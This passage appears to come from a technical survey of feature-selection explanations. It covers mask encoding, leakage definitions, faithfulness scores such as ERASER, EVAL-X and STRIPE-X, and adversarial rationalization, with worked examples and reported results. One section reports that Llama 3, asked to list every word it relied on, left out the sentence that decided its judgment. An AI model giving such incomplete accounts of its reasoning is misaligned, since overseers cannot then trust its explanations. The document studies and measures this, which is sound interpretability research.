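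Leaving the switch out of an explanation does not prove encoding, though. LIME, an older method that approximates a trained model around one input, trains no selector, yet it left out the switch in 82% of inputs when the features were uncorrelated.

### Label leakage and feature leakage

A mask can correlate with the answer even when there is no encoding. Suppose a selector always keeps $x_1$ and adds $x_2$ only when $x_1 = 0$. The mask reveals $x_1$, and perhaps a lot about the answer, but $x_1$ is already in the selected part. A definition of encoding therefore has to account for the selected values.

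Oosterhuis and colleagues give two definitions that do. Write $S$ for the set of kept features, as before. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection that can occur,

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{mask} = S).$$

On the left is the probability of the answer given the kept values. On the right is the same probability for someone who also knows that this selector chose to keep exactly these features. Label leakage means that the two differ. Feature leakage is the same thing for the left-out values, so a selector is free of it if

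$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S,\ \text{mask} = S).$$

Their example has two independent fair bits, and the answer $y$ is the sum of the two.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the selector keeps | Answers possible from the kept value alone | Actual $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |

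In the first row, the predictor sees that $x_1$ is 1. That value alone would leave two equally likely answers, 1 and 2, but the selector keeps $x_1$ only when both bits are 1, so the mask reveals the answer (label leakage) and the value of $x_2$ (feature leakage). The second and third rows work the same way. In the last row, the selector keeps nothing, which it does only when both bits are 0, so the empty mask reveals both bits and the answer.

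The predictor is always right, although the selector keeps only three of the eight values in the table. If the predictor could use only the kept values, it would give the correct answer a probability of 1/2 in the first three rows and 1/4 in the last. Its average loss would then be 1.25 bits, not much less than the 1.5-bit entropy of $y$.

Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the values it keeps:

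$$P(\text{mask} = S \mid x_S, x_{\text{rest}}, y) = P(\text{mask} = S \mid x_S).$$

Bayes' rule shows why. For the left-out features it gives

$$p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S,\ \text{mask} = S) = p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x_S)\, \frac{P(\text{mask} = S \mid x_S, x_{\text{rest}})}{P(\text{mask} = S \mid x_S)}.$$

Learning the mask changes nothing if the fraction always equals 1, that is, if the left-out values don't influence the choice. The selector in the table fails this test because it always keeps only $x_1$ when the bits are 1 and 1, and never does so when they are 1 and 0, although $x_1$ is the same in both cases. One such pair is enough to prove leakage, but proving that there is none requires ruling out every possible pair.

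The condition is very strict. Suppose a selector must keep exactly one of two features, and every combination of values can occur. The probability of keeping $x_1$ may depend only on $x_1$, and the probability of keeping $x_2$ only on $x_2$. The two probabilities must also add up to 1. If $x_1$ changes while $x_2$ stays the same, the probability of keeping $x_2$ cannot change, so the probability of keeping $x_1$ cannot change either. Both probabilities are therefore constant, and the selector must choose without using the features' values. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that the same holds for any number of features, and accept this as an unavoidable consequence of their definition.

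It rules out an explanation that many people would want, one that points to the single most telling sentence of a review. To find that sentence, a selector has to compare it with sentences it will not show, so its choice leaks information about them. A selector can still adapt to its input if it keeps every feature it has consulted, as the one above does when it adds $x_2$ only after seeing that $x_1 = 0$. Oosterhuis and colleagues build a sequential method on this idea.

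They also used the condition to test existing methods. In a small problem with ten binary features, they computed the lowest error that any selector without leakage can reach for a given average number of kept features. L2X, INVASE and TabNet (a network that selects features over several steps) all had errors below this limit, which proves that they leaked. So did REAL-X, even though it trains its predictor on random masks to prevent encoding. TabNet predicted the answer perfectly from two features, although the answer depends on all ten. But the training data contained every possible input, so the test could not show whether the methods' codes would fail on new data.

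### Encoding as conditional dependence

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, put the definition in terms of dependence. Let $E_S$ be 1 if the selector keeps exactly the features in $S$, and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for selections that have a positive probability in total,

$$Y \not\perp E_S \mid x_S,$$

that is, if the answer still depends on whether the selector made this choice once the kept values are known.

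In one example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair bits. If $c = 1$, the answer equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. The selector keeps $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second. Someone who knows only the value of $a$ should expect the answer to match it with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 when $c = 1$ and 0.5 when $c = 0$. Someone who also knows that the selector chose $a$ can conclude that $c = 1$ and raise this to 0.9. The explanation therefore encodes the value of $c$ without showing $c$ itself.

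If the answer is independent of $E_S$ given the kept values, then learning that $E_S = 1$ does not change its probability. That is the same equation as for no label leakage. So for selectors that work from the input alone, the two definitions agree, apart from selections of probability zero. (Puli and colleagues themselves use "label leakage" for explanations computed with access to the observed label.)

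Unlike Puli and colleagues, Oosterhuis and colleagues also forbid feature leakage. They argue that revealing a feature also reveals the label wherever the two correlate, but a leaked feature may be irrelevant to the label. Suppose the label is $a$, and the selector always keeps $a$ and adds an irrelevant feature $b$ whenever another irrelevant bit, $c$, is 1. The mask reveals $c$, so there is feature leakage, but it adds no information about the label, so the explanation doesn't encode. For a reader who wants to know what the prediction depends on, this leak is harmless, and the definition by Puli and colleagues is more useful. It guarantees that an explanation that doesn't encode contains every informative feature that influenced the selection.

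Their definition also covers a kind of encoding that is hard for readers to notice. Suppose a reviewer writes that the movie was "not great" and the day was "terrible". The selector uses "not great" to predict that the review is negative, but keeps "terrible" because that word alone is a stronger sign of a negative review. The kept word looks like good evidence even though it describes the day. More generally, a selector encodes in this way if it first predicts the answer from all the features and then keeps the one that points to that answer most strongly. This requires no secret code, so a separately trained predictor can benefit too.

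Encoding can occur without joint training. In 2024, Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to judge short movie reviews and list all the words it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the day and one for the movie, and ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the movie but not the sentence that determined which one applied. Puli and colleagues built these reviews around a switch, so the figure does not measure how often language models encode when they explain ordinary text.

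## Measuring the information left out, and what it says about faithfulness

Researchers can test the unselected features in two ways. They can train a new predictor on them, which shows how much information about the answer they contain. Or they can give these features to the network being explained, which shows how much of that information the network can use. The two tests can give different results. Scores for explanations differ mainly in which test they use and which part of the input they apply it to.

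### Retraining and reuse

A new predictor trains on inputs with gaps, so gaps do not confuse it. Its accuracy is a fair measure of what the data contain, except that it can also learn from where the gaps are. For example, the selector that keeps the first word of negative reviews and the last word of positive ones leaves a blank at the start of every negative review and at the end of every positive one. A new predictor would classify every review correctly from the position of the blank, even if the remaining words were gibberish.

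The original network was usually trained only on complete inputs. Jethani and colleagues point out that masked inputs therefore come from a different distribution than the training data, and training did not determine how the network handles them. If its confidence drops when some words are removed, those words may have been important, or the network may handle missing words badly.

### Two identical features

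Suppose features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both exact copies of the answer, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network uses only $x_1$. It gives a probability of 0.95 to the answer that matches $x_1$, or 0.5 to each answer if $x_1$ is blank.

| Explanation keeps | Accuracy of a new predictor on the remainder | Original network's probability for its first answer, given the remainder |
|---|---|---|
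| $x_1$ | 100% | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 100% | 0.95 |

The explanation that keeps $x_1$ is faithful to the model and the one that keeps $x_2$ is not, but remainder accuracy is 100% for both. High remainder accuracy therefore shows only that the unselected features also predict the answer, not that the explanation is unfaithful. Reusing the original network gives the right result here, because its confidence falls only when $x_1$ is missing.

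Training the new predictor to imitate the network would not help, because both copies predict the network's answers equally well. To find out which copy the network uses, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone, which creates an input that never occurs in the data.

The result then depends on how the researcher fills the gap. If the gap is filled with zero, the network treats a missing $x_1$ as a real 0. Removing $x_1$ lowers the answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.05 when the answer is 1, but changes nothing when the answer is 0, even though the network uses no other feature. If a network instead uses both copies and answers 1 whenever either is 1, removing one copy has no effect on an input where both are 1, so each copy looks unimportant when tested alone.

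### The ERASER scores

ERASER, a benchmark from 2020 for models that select rationales from text, reuses the original network for both parts of the input. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class on the full text. The class stays fixed while the researcher deletes words. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define the benchmark's two scores as

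$$\text{sufficiency score} = s(x) - s(x_S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness score} = s(x) - s(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

Each score is the drop in the network's probability for a given text and selection. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the selected words alone should keep the probability high. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because deleting those words should lower the probability. For explanations that rank words, ERASER averages the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. With the two copied features, the faithful explanation scores 0 on sufficiency and 0.45 on comprehensiveness, while the unfaithful one scores 0.45 on sufficiency and 0 on comprehensiveness.

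Mask encoding most easily gets a misleadingly good sufficiency score when the network being tested is the jointly trained predictor, because that predictor has learned the code. Given a meaningless first word, it predicts with certainty that the review is negative, so $s(x_S)$ is 1 and no selection could score better. An ordinary network trained on full texts has not learned this code, but other kinds of encoding can still score well when it is the network tested.

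The earlier example of Puli and colleagues shows how. There the bit $c$ is a switch that decides whether the answer follows $a$ or $b$, in either case with 90% reliability. Compare three explanations:

- "Switch hidden" keeps only the relevant bit, $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$. It encodes the value of $c$.
- "Switch shown" keeps the same bit and also $c$. It does not encode.
- "Always $a$" keeps $a$ for every input. It does not encode either, since its mask never changes.

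If a network always outputs the true probability given the features it receives, the average sufficiency score is 0 for showing the switch, 0.2 for hiding it and 0.3 for always keeping $a$. The average comprehensiveness score is 0.4 for both showing and hiding the switch, and 0.2 for always keeping $a$. Comprehensiveness therefore does not distinguish hiding the switch from showing it, and the encoding explanation, which hides the switch, scores better than "always $a$" on both measures.

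### ROAR and FRESH

In ROAR ("remove and retrain", 2019), as Puli and colleagues describe it, the researcher blanks out the selected features in every input, trains a new predictor on the rest, and measures how badly that predictor does. An explanation gets the best possible score if the new predictor does no better than guessing without any input. Puli and colleagues describe FRESH, a 2020 method for text, as the same test with the selected features deleted instead of blanked out, so that there are no gaps that could reveal information.

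This test often catches codes based on position. L2X kept a single pixel of each handwritten digit, and a new predictor could surely still recognise the digit from the other 783. But an explanation that hides the switch gets a perfect score. When $c = 1$, the remainder is $b$, which is then irrelevant, and $c$, which doesn't predict the answer on its own. When $c = 0$, the same is true with $a$ in place of $b$, so the new predictor is right only 50% of the time. Puli and colleagues prove that both ROAR and FRESH give this explanation their best score. The new predictor is also right 50% of the time when the explanation shows the switch, so neither test can distinguish the two explanations. "Always $a$" scores worse than both because its remainder predicts the answer with 70% accuracy.

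Jethani and colleagues describe ROAR differently, as training and testing the new predictor on the selected features. This version has the opposite weakness, because the new predictor can learn whatever code the selector uses. On L2X's single pixels, it would do about as well as L2X's own predictor. For text, deleting the blanks would help only a little. It hides the position of a kept word, but a predictor can often distinguish a typical first word from a typical last one, and a code that uses full stops and commas would still work.

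### EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to stop a new predictor from learning the code. It scores the selected features with a predictor trained, like the one in REAL-X, only on random masks. These keep each feature with probability one half whatever the input, so they carry no information about the answer and the predictor has to rely on the values. The score is the average log-probability of the correct answer,

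$$\text{EVAL-X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X_S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the selector's choice for each input and $p(Y \mid X_S)$ is the probability of the answer given only the kept values. Scores closer to zero are better, and all values below use natural logarithms.

One predictor has to handle every possible set of features, and it may not predict well for all of them. In one check, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each set and found that EVAL-X gave similar results.

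They also ran the test on chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A network given the full image was right 78.0% of the time. L2X selected at most ten regions per image. Using only those regions, its own predictor was right 75.0% of the time, but EVAL-X was right only 54.0% of the time, which is close to guessing. As with the handwritten digits, unfamiliar input may explain part of this drop.

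Puli and colleagues say that a score detects encoding weakly if no encoding explanation can reach the best possible score, and strongly if every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X detects encoding weakly but not strongly.

The proof of weak detection compares an explanation's score with the best possible score, which comes from keeping all features. The gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities given the full input and those given the kept values. It is zero only if the kept values give the same probabilities as the full input. In that case, also knowing the mask would not change the probabilities, because the selector computed the mask from the full input.

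Useful explanations rarely reach the best score, because they have to be short. When only one feature is allowed, an explanation that hides the switch scores $0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 = -0.44$, because the predictor gives the kept value a probability of 0.7 and that value is right 90% of the time. Always keeping $a$ scores −0.61, and always keeping $c$ scores −0.69. Puli and colleagues prove that −0.44 is the highest score any one-feature explanation can get here. A user who picks the one-feature explanation with the highest EVAL-X score may therefore well choose one that encodes.

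Replacing the log-probability with accuracy makes detection worse. With the switch hidden, the predictor guesses that the answer equals the kept bit and is right 90% of the time, as often as with the full input. Puli and colleagues observed such ties in simulations, both for accuracy and for a related ranking measure. Accuracy under EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues reported, can therefore reveal L2X's pixel code but completely miss a hidden switch.

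Errors in the predictor can also undermine the score. Puli and colleagues construct a case with two features of pure noise, where a badly trained EVAL-X predictor always answers 1 when shown the first and 0 when shown the second. A selector that works out the correct answer from other features can get a perfect score by keeping whichever noise feature makes the predictor give that answer.

### STRIPE-X

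Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding from EVAL-X. The penalty measures how strongly the answer still depends on the selector's choice, recorded by the indicator $E_S$ from the definition of encoding, once the kept values are known:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S; Y \mid X_S = x_S)\big].$$

The average runs over the selections and values that occur in the explanations, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The proof that STRIPE-X ranks non-encoding explanations higher has three steps.

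1. If an explanation does not encode, $\phi$ is zero and its score is the same as under EVAL-X. Its kept values can't be worse than no information at all, so the score is at least $-H(Y)$. For two equally likely answers this is −0.69.
2. If an explanation encodes, $\phi$ is positive. Its EVAL-X score is at most $-H(Y \mid X)$, the score for keeping everything.
3. A large enough $\alpha$ therefore pushes the encoding explanation below $-H(Y)$, and so below every explanation that does not encode.

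The table applies all the scores to the example with the switch, assuming exact probabilities. With the switch hidden, $\phi$ is 0.10.

| Score | Better if | Switch hidden (encodes) | Switch shown | Always $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERASER sufficiency | low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| ERASER comprehensiveness | high | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy of a new predictor on the remainder | low | 50% | 50% | 70% |
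| EVAL-X | high | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| STRIPE-X, α = 20 | high | −2.48 | −0.33 | −0.61 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks the encoding explanation last.

The guarantee is limited because the $\alpha$ it requires depends on how much the explanation encodes. In this example, any $\alpha$ above 2.5 puts the encoding explanation's score below the threshold of −0.69. But an explanation that leaves out the switch for only one input in a thousand has a far smaller $\phi$ and can stay above the threshold even at $\alpha = 20$. With exact probabilities, a score below $-H(Y)$ proves encoding, but an encoding explanation can also score above it.

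In practice, researchers have to estimate $\phi$. Mutual information is symmetric, so they can test whether the label helps predict the selector's choice instead of whether the choice helps predict the label. Puli and colleagues train a model to predict the choice from the kept values, with and without the label, and measure how much its predictions differ. They set $\alpha$ to 20 because this put known encoding explanations below known non-encoding ones, so their experiments on known cases are not an independent test of that value.

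One of these experiments used images with four patches, two showing a color and two each showing a cat or a dog. The label was the top animal if the color was blue and the bottom animal if it was red. Puli and colleagues scored five explanations they had built by hand. In their ROAR column, a higher number means the remainder predicts the label less well, and 0.69 is chance level.

| Explanation | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
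|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and the relevant animal | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of two color patches, chosen according to the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the full prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The relevant animal without the color | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR gave two encoding explanations the same score as the best explanation, and EVAL-X ranked both above the explanation that always kept the bottom animal. STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below −0.69. Puli and colleagues then ran REAL-X with a limit of one patch, and for every image it produced the explanation in the last row.

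The margin in the last row is small. The penalty there is 0.46, so the estimate of $\phi$ is 0.023. If each patch identified its animal with certainty, the exact value of $\phi$ would be 0.22, about ten times the estimate. Imperfect networks probably made the encoding look weaker than it was. With $\alpha = 10$, this explanation would have scored −0.64, above the threshold.

### Explanations written by a language model

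The experiment with Llama 3 and short movie reviews, described in the previous section, tested STRIPE-X on explanations whose origin the researchers did not control. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 reviews and kept the 8,136 for which Llama 3 had made one of its five most common selections. They trained two small language models to estimate the two parts of the STRIPE-X score, EVAL-X and $\phi$. EVAL-X was −0.497 and $\phi$ was 0.114, which gave a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

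Individual cases show the same thing without any estimate. One review called the day resplendent and the movie hollow, and Llama 3 listed only "hollow" in its explanation. When only the closing sentence changed, to an instruction to swap the adjectives, Llama 3 listed "resplendent" instead. Its choice of word must therefore have depended on a sentence that the explanation left out.

The prompt included instructions to list all the words the model had looked at and to list as few words as possible, and Llama 3 may have given the second instruction priority. The prompt's worked examples explained that the second sentence determines which adjective applies, but they didn't include a finished list of words. An explicit instruction to list everything was not enough for this model and this prompt. The experiment tested one model from 2024 with this prompt, so it doesn't show how newer models respond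 or what Llama 3 would do if instructed only to be complete.

### Scores that contradict each other

Mask encoding aside, established criteria for faithfulness can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a network that has four input features. They compare the ERASER scores with infidelity, which applies to explanations that assign numbers to features. Such an explanation predicts how much the network's output will change when the input changes, and infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions. The ERASER scores use only the two features with the highest numbers. In terms of probabilities, the results are:

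| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (low is better) | ERASER sufficiency (low is better) | ERASER comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The best choice differs for each criterion. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the probability from 1 to 0.40, more than removing any other single feature. An explanation that correctly predicts these individual effects has zero infidelity and ranks feature 1 first. But keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a probability of 0.05, which makes them the least sufficient pair.

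Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not mainly errors in measuring one agreed quantity, because a list of selected features has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to read it. It can mean that the prediction depends on these features, which the comprehensiveness score tests, or that they are enough to support the prediction, which the sufficiency score tests. They rewrite eight criteria in a common form and find that the criteria differ in how the explanation is interpreted, which changed inputs it is tested on, and how the results are combined. The appropriate criterion therefore depends on what the explanation is for.

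Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values assigns 2 to each of the first two features, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted feature would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. For the purpose of correcting errors, the notice leaves out the wrong information, even if it is accurate about each factor's share of the score.

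The proof shows that criteria can conflict, but not how often they do for real networks. The common form also covers only tests that compare a fixed network's outputs on different inputs, which excludes ROAR and other tests that train a new predictor, but the argument applies to those too. Remainder accuracy measures whether the unselected features can also predict the answer, so finding out which features a network used requires a different test.

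### Whether leakage makes an explanation worse

All these scores treat encoding as a fault. A similar assumption about leakage in concept-based models, which offer a different kind of explanation, has recently been challenged. These models first estimate concepts named by people, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predict the answer from those estimates. Leakage occurs when the internal representation of a concept carries information about the answer, or about other concepts, that the concept itself does not contain. Critics of leakage say it makes the models uninterpretable. They also worry that correcting a concept will have unpredictable effects, and that leakage can help a model learn misleading shortcuts.

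Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is often necessary. If the list of concepts lacks something the task needs, a model without leakage can't be accurate. He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and the information about each concept sits in a separate component that a user can correct. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the prediction loss after every concept is set to its true value.

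Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on a data set with 200 bird species, giving the models only 22 of the 112 available concepts. One model also had 500 unlabelled internal signals through which it could pass extra information. It identified the species with 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a model designed to prevent leakage, and recognised the concepts almost equally well (93.65% against 93.90% on a ranking measure). It also responded well to corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five internal signals with the largest weights. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, about as many as two separately trained models without leakage had in common (4.45). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was 2.01.

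He concludes that claims of lost interpretability cannot be tested until critics define interpretability. But he concedes that leakage can do harm. Some leaky models hardly responded to corrections when concepts were missing, and he accepts that the concern about shortcuts is legitimate. His measures also show only how the model treats the named concepts, not how much of a particular prediction came from the 500 unnamed signals.

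Part of this argument applies to feature masks. A partial explanation can be useful, and whether a leak is harmful depends on what the reader wants to do. A strict length limit creates a similar trade-off. In the three-bit example with one feature allowed, hiding the switch gives 90% accuracy, while always keeping $a$ gives 70%.

The claim that leakage is necessary applies less well to selectors. A concept-based model can't use a concept that nobody has labelled, but a selector has every feature available and could include the switch if the penalty or limit allowed it. The bird model also keeps its extra signals separate from the named concepts, so a user can know they exist. With mask encoding, the extra information comes from the choice of the same features that the reader takes as evidence, and nothing marks it as extra.

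Espinosa Zarlenga's test of correcting a concept separates some cases. If someone changes the value of L2X's single pixel, a predictor that relies only on the pixel's position gives the same answer, so the value shown to the reader plays no part in the prediction. If someone changes the kept bit in the example with the hidden switch, the predictor's answer changes, as it should, so the explanation is correct about the bit it shows. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to know how the answer depends on that bit for this input, but a reader who wants to know when the other bit would matter instead also needs to see the switch.

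## Training against a second predictor that sees only the remainder

The shared training objective does not score the remainder. One remedy is to train a second predictor on the remainder and raise the selector's loss when that predictor does well. The second predictor learns to use any evidence outside the selection, while the selector learns to leave as little there as possible.

### Finding every personal attack in a comment

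*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) used a second predictor of this kind to mark personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. Moderators could use the marked words to decide whether to remove a comment and to tell its author why. One insult may be enough for a classifier to flag the comment, but marking only that insult could suggest that the others were acceptable.

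They started from the method of Lei and colleagues, in which the predictor estimates how strongly a comment attacks someone, from 0 to 1. The opponent $g$ makes the same estimate from the remainder $R$, and the selector's loss gets an extra term,

$$\big[g(R) - g(\text{blank})\big]^2,$$

where "blank" is a comment with every word blanked out. The term is lowest when the remainder tells the opponent no more than a blank page would. It does not reward the selector for making the opponent wrong, which would be a worse goal, because a remainder that reliably points to the wrong answer is still informative.

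A good selector picks out several phrases of a hostile comment and nothing of a polite one, so the second predictor could detect hostile comments just by looking for gaps in the remainder. Carton and colleagues therefore sort each training batch by score and, for about half the comments, replace the mask with that of the comment at the opposite end of the order. Polite comments then have gaps as often as hostile ones, so the second predictor has to rely on the remaining words.

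To test the explanations, 40 students marked attacks in 1,089 comments, and Carton and colleagues set aside about half of these comments for the final test. Training against the opponent raised the share of marked words that the selector found from 49% to 58%. Precision stayed at 48% and prediction accuracy at 95%.

Only 29% of the comments with an attack contained more than one, which limited the room for improvement. The selector without an opponent also kept more text than its objective required. When Carton and colleagues removed one phrase at a time from its selections, the objective improved in 65% of cases, compared with 47% for the selector with an opponent. They suggest that the extra phrases were a hedge against uncertainty about the prediction. None of these results measures how much predictive information is left in the remainder.

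### The three-player method

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* independently proposed a similar design to prevent mask encoding. Its three players are the selector, the predictor and the opponent.

1. The selector produces a mask, which splits the text into the selected part $A$ and the remainder $R$, each with blanks in place of the missing words.
2. The predictor estimates the label from $A$. Its loss is the cross-entropy $L_p = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_1(Y \mid A)]$, where $p_1$ is the probability it assigns to the correct label.
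3. The opponent estimates the label from $R$, with the loss $L_c = \mathbb{E}[-\log p_2(Y \mid R)]$.
4. The predictor and the opponent each change their weights to lower their own loss.
5. The selector changes its weights to lower

$$L_p + \lambda_g \max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0) + \text{penalties for size and fragmentation}.$$

The size penalty applies only when the selector keeps more than a set number of words, and the fragmentation penalty applies only when it switches between keeping and dropping words too often. The middle term is zero if the opponent's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least a margin $h$, and otherwise grows with the shortfall.

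If both predictors are as good as possible, $L_p$ equals $H(Y \mid A)$ and $L_c$ equals $H(Y \mid R)$. The margin term is then zero exactly when

$$I(Y;A) - I(Y;R) \ge h.$$

The paper's theorem is that a selector minimizes the loss if its selected part is sufficient, its margin is at least $h$, and its masks stay within the limits on size and fragmentation. The proof bounds each term of the loss. $L_p$ is at least $H(Y \mid X)$ and equals it only if the selected part is sufficient. Each of the other terms is at least zero and equals zero only if the selector meets the corresponding condition. A selector that meets all the conditions therefore minimizes every term at once.

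The remainder can still be informative when a gap of $h$ is required. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss, the selected part determines it, and $h$ is 0.3 bits. The remainder may then hold up to 0.7 bits of information about the label, which is enough to predict it with about 95% accuracy if both labels are equally hard to predict. A larger $h$ is stricter, but it may require a gap that no selection can produce.

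The theorem also assumes an ideal opponent. A real opponent's loss can be high either because the remainder holds little information or because the opponent has not yet learned to use it. The selector gets the same reward in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to freeze the trained selector and train a new predictor on the remainder.

Finally, the selector's training signal differs from the loss in the theorem. The paper replaces $L_p$ and $L_c$ with accuracies when it updates the selector, to keep the signal bounded. Evidence that changes only a prediction's confidence, like the second noisy copy in the earlier example, then no longer affects the signal.

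### Why the opponent discourages mask encoding

The selected part and the remainder each reveal the whole mask, because the blanks in either one mark the words that are in the other. If a selector keeps the first word of negative reviews and the last word of positive ones, the second predictor can infer the label from the position of the blank as easily as the first predictor can.

The same holds for any code. By the earlier split of $I(Y;A)$, the selected part contains the information in the mask $M$ plus whatever the kept values $V$ add. The remainder splits in the same way, with the left-out values $W$ in place of $V$:

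$$I(Y;R) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;W \mid M).$$

The mask contributes equally to both parts, so it cancels from the difference between them, and a code cannot help the selector reach the margin. While the margin is unmet and both predictors are ideal, the selector's loss is, apart from constants and penalties,

$$-I(Y;M) - (1+\lambda_g)\, I(Y;V \mid M) + \lambda_g\, I(Y;W \mid M).$$

Without an opponent, a bit of information from the kept words counts the same in the selector's objective as a bit from the mask, but adding the opponent makes it count $1+\lambda_g$ times as much. Suppose $\lambda_g = 1$ and the label carries 1 bit. The code with first and last words scores −1. A selection that conveys the label through its words, with an uninformative mask, and leaves 0.4 bits in the remainder scores −2 + 0.4 = −1.6, which is better because lower scores are preferred. If the remainder repeats the label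 completely, that selection scores −2 + 1 = −1, so the objective no longer favors it over the code.

The opponent gives the selector more reason to select real evidence, but the selector can still benefit from using a code. Once the margin is met, only $L_p$ and the penalties remain, and the mask can again lower $L_p$ as much as the words can. The opponent also misses the hidden switch from the earlier three-bit example. The remainder doesn't help it predict the label whether the selector hides the switch or shows it, so the size penalty still favors hiding it.

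The mask swap that Carton and colleagues use removes this protection, because their opponent cannot learn a code from the pattern of gaps. The swap makes sense for their task, where the mask should depend on whether a comment contains an attack. An opponent that could read the mask would penalize the selector for marking attacks correctly.

### Results on beer reviews and relations

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested two selectors, each with and without an opponent. One came from Lei and colleagues, and the other was the paper's own, which also receives a label predicted from the full text. One task used the passage about appearance from a beer review, and selectors kept eight words on average. The other used a sentence with two marked nouns, and the label was one of 19 relations between them, such as cause and effect. Selectors kept six words on average in that task.

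| Selection | Beer, accuracy from selected part | Beer, accuracy from remainder | Relations, accuracy from selected part | Relations, accuracy from remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% | 73.5% | 36.8% |
| Lei and colleagues, with opponent | 82.9% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 30.9% |
| Label predicted first | 87.0% | 85.8% | 75.2% | 56.6% |
| Label predicted first, with opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% | 76.2% | 29.1% |
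| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 64.9% |
| Whole text | 87.1% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 4.9% |

For the older selector on beer reviews, remainder accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. The evaluation set had fewer than 1,700 reviews, so each accuracy has a standard error of more than one point, and the fall could be due to chance. Remainder accuracy for the other selector clearly fell, by 12.2 points, but this mostly undid a problem that the extra input had caused. Without an opponent, this selector left a more informative remainder than a random choice of words did. With the opponent, it did about as well as the older selector did without one, and accuracy on its remainder was still 22 points higher than on an empty text. The results on relations are better, because remainder accuracy ended well below where either selector had started.

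The comparison may also overstate how much the opponent helps. For selectors trained without an opponent, the paper reports the accuracy of a separate predictor trained on the unselected words. For selectors trained with one, it reports the accuracy of the opponent itself, which had to learn while the selector kept changing. A new predictor trained on the final remainders might be more accurate.

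In three of the four comparisons, adding the opponent also improved predictions from the selected part. One possible reason is that the opponent can free a selector from interlocking. In the earlier numerical example, the selector picks the weaker of two sentences, and the predictor's loss is 2. Moving a small fraction $p$ of the choices to the better sentence raises that loss by $8p$. It also raises the opponent's loss by $19p$, assuming that the opponent, which is trained on the better sentence, has the same losses as a predictor fitted to that sentence. While the margin is unmet, the selector's loss then changes by $(8 - 11\lambda_g)p$. This change is negative if $\lambda_g$ is above about 0.73, so gradient training starts to move the selector toward the better sentence.

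### Agreement with annotators and a human test

On full beer reviews, the paper compared the selected words with the sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. When selectors kept 20% of the words, training against the opponent raised the share of marked words they found from 80.0% to 85.2% for the older selector, and from 59.6% to 79.4% for the one that predicts the label first. Ratings for different aspects of a beer correlate, so the unselected words may still help predict the appearance rating even when the selector finds more of the marked words.

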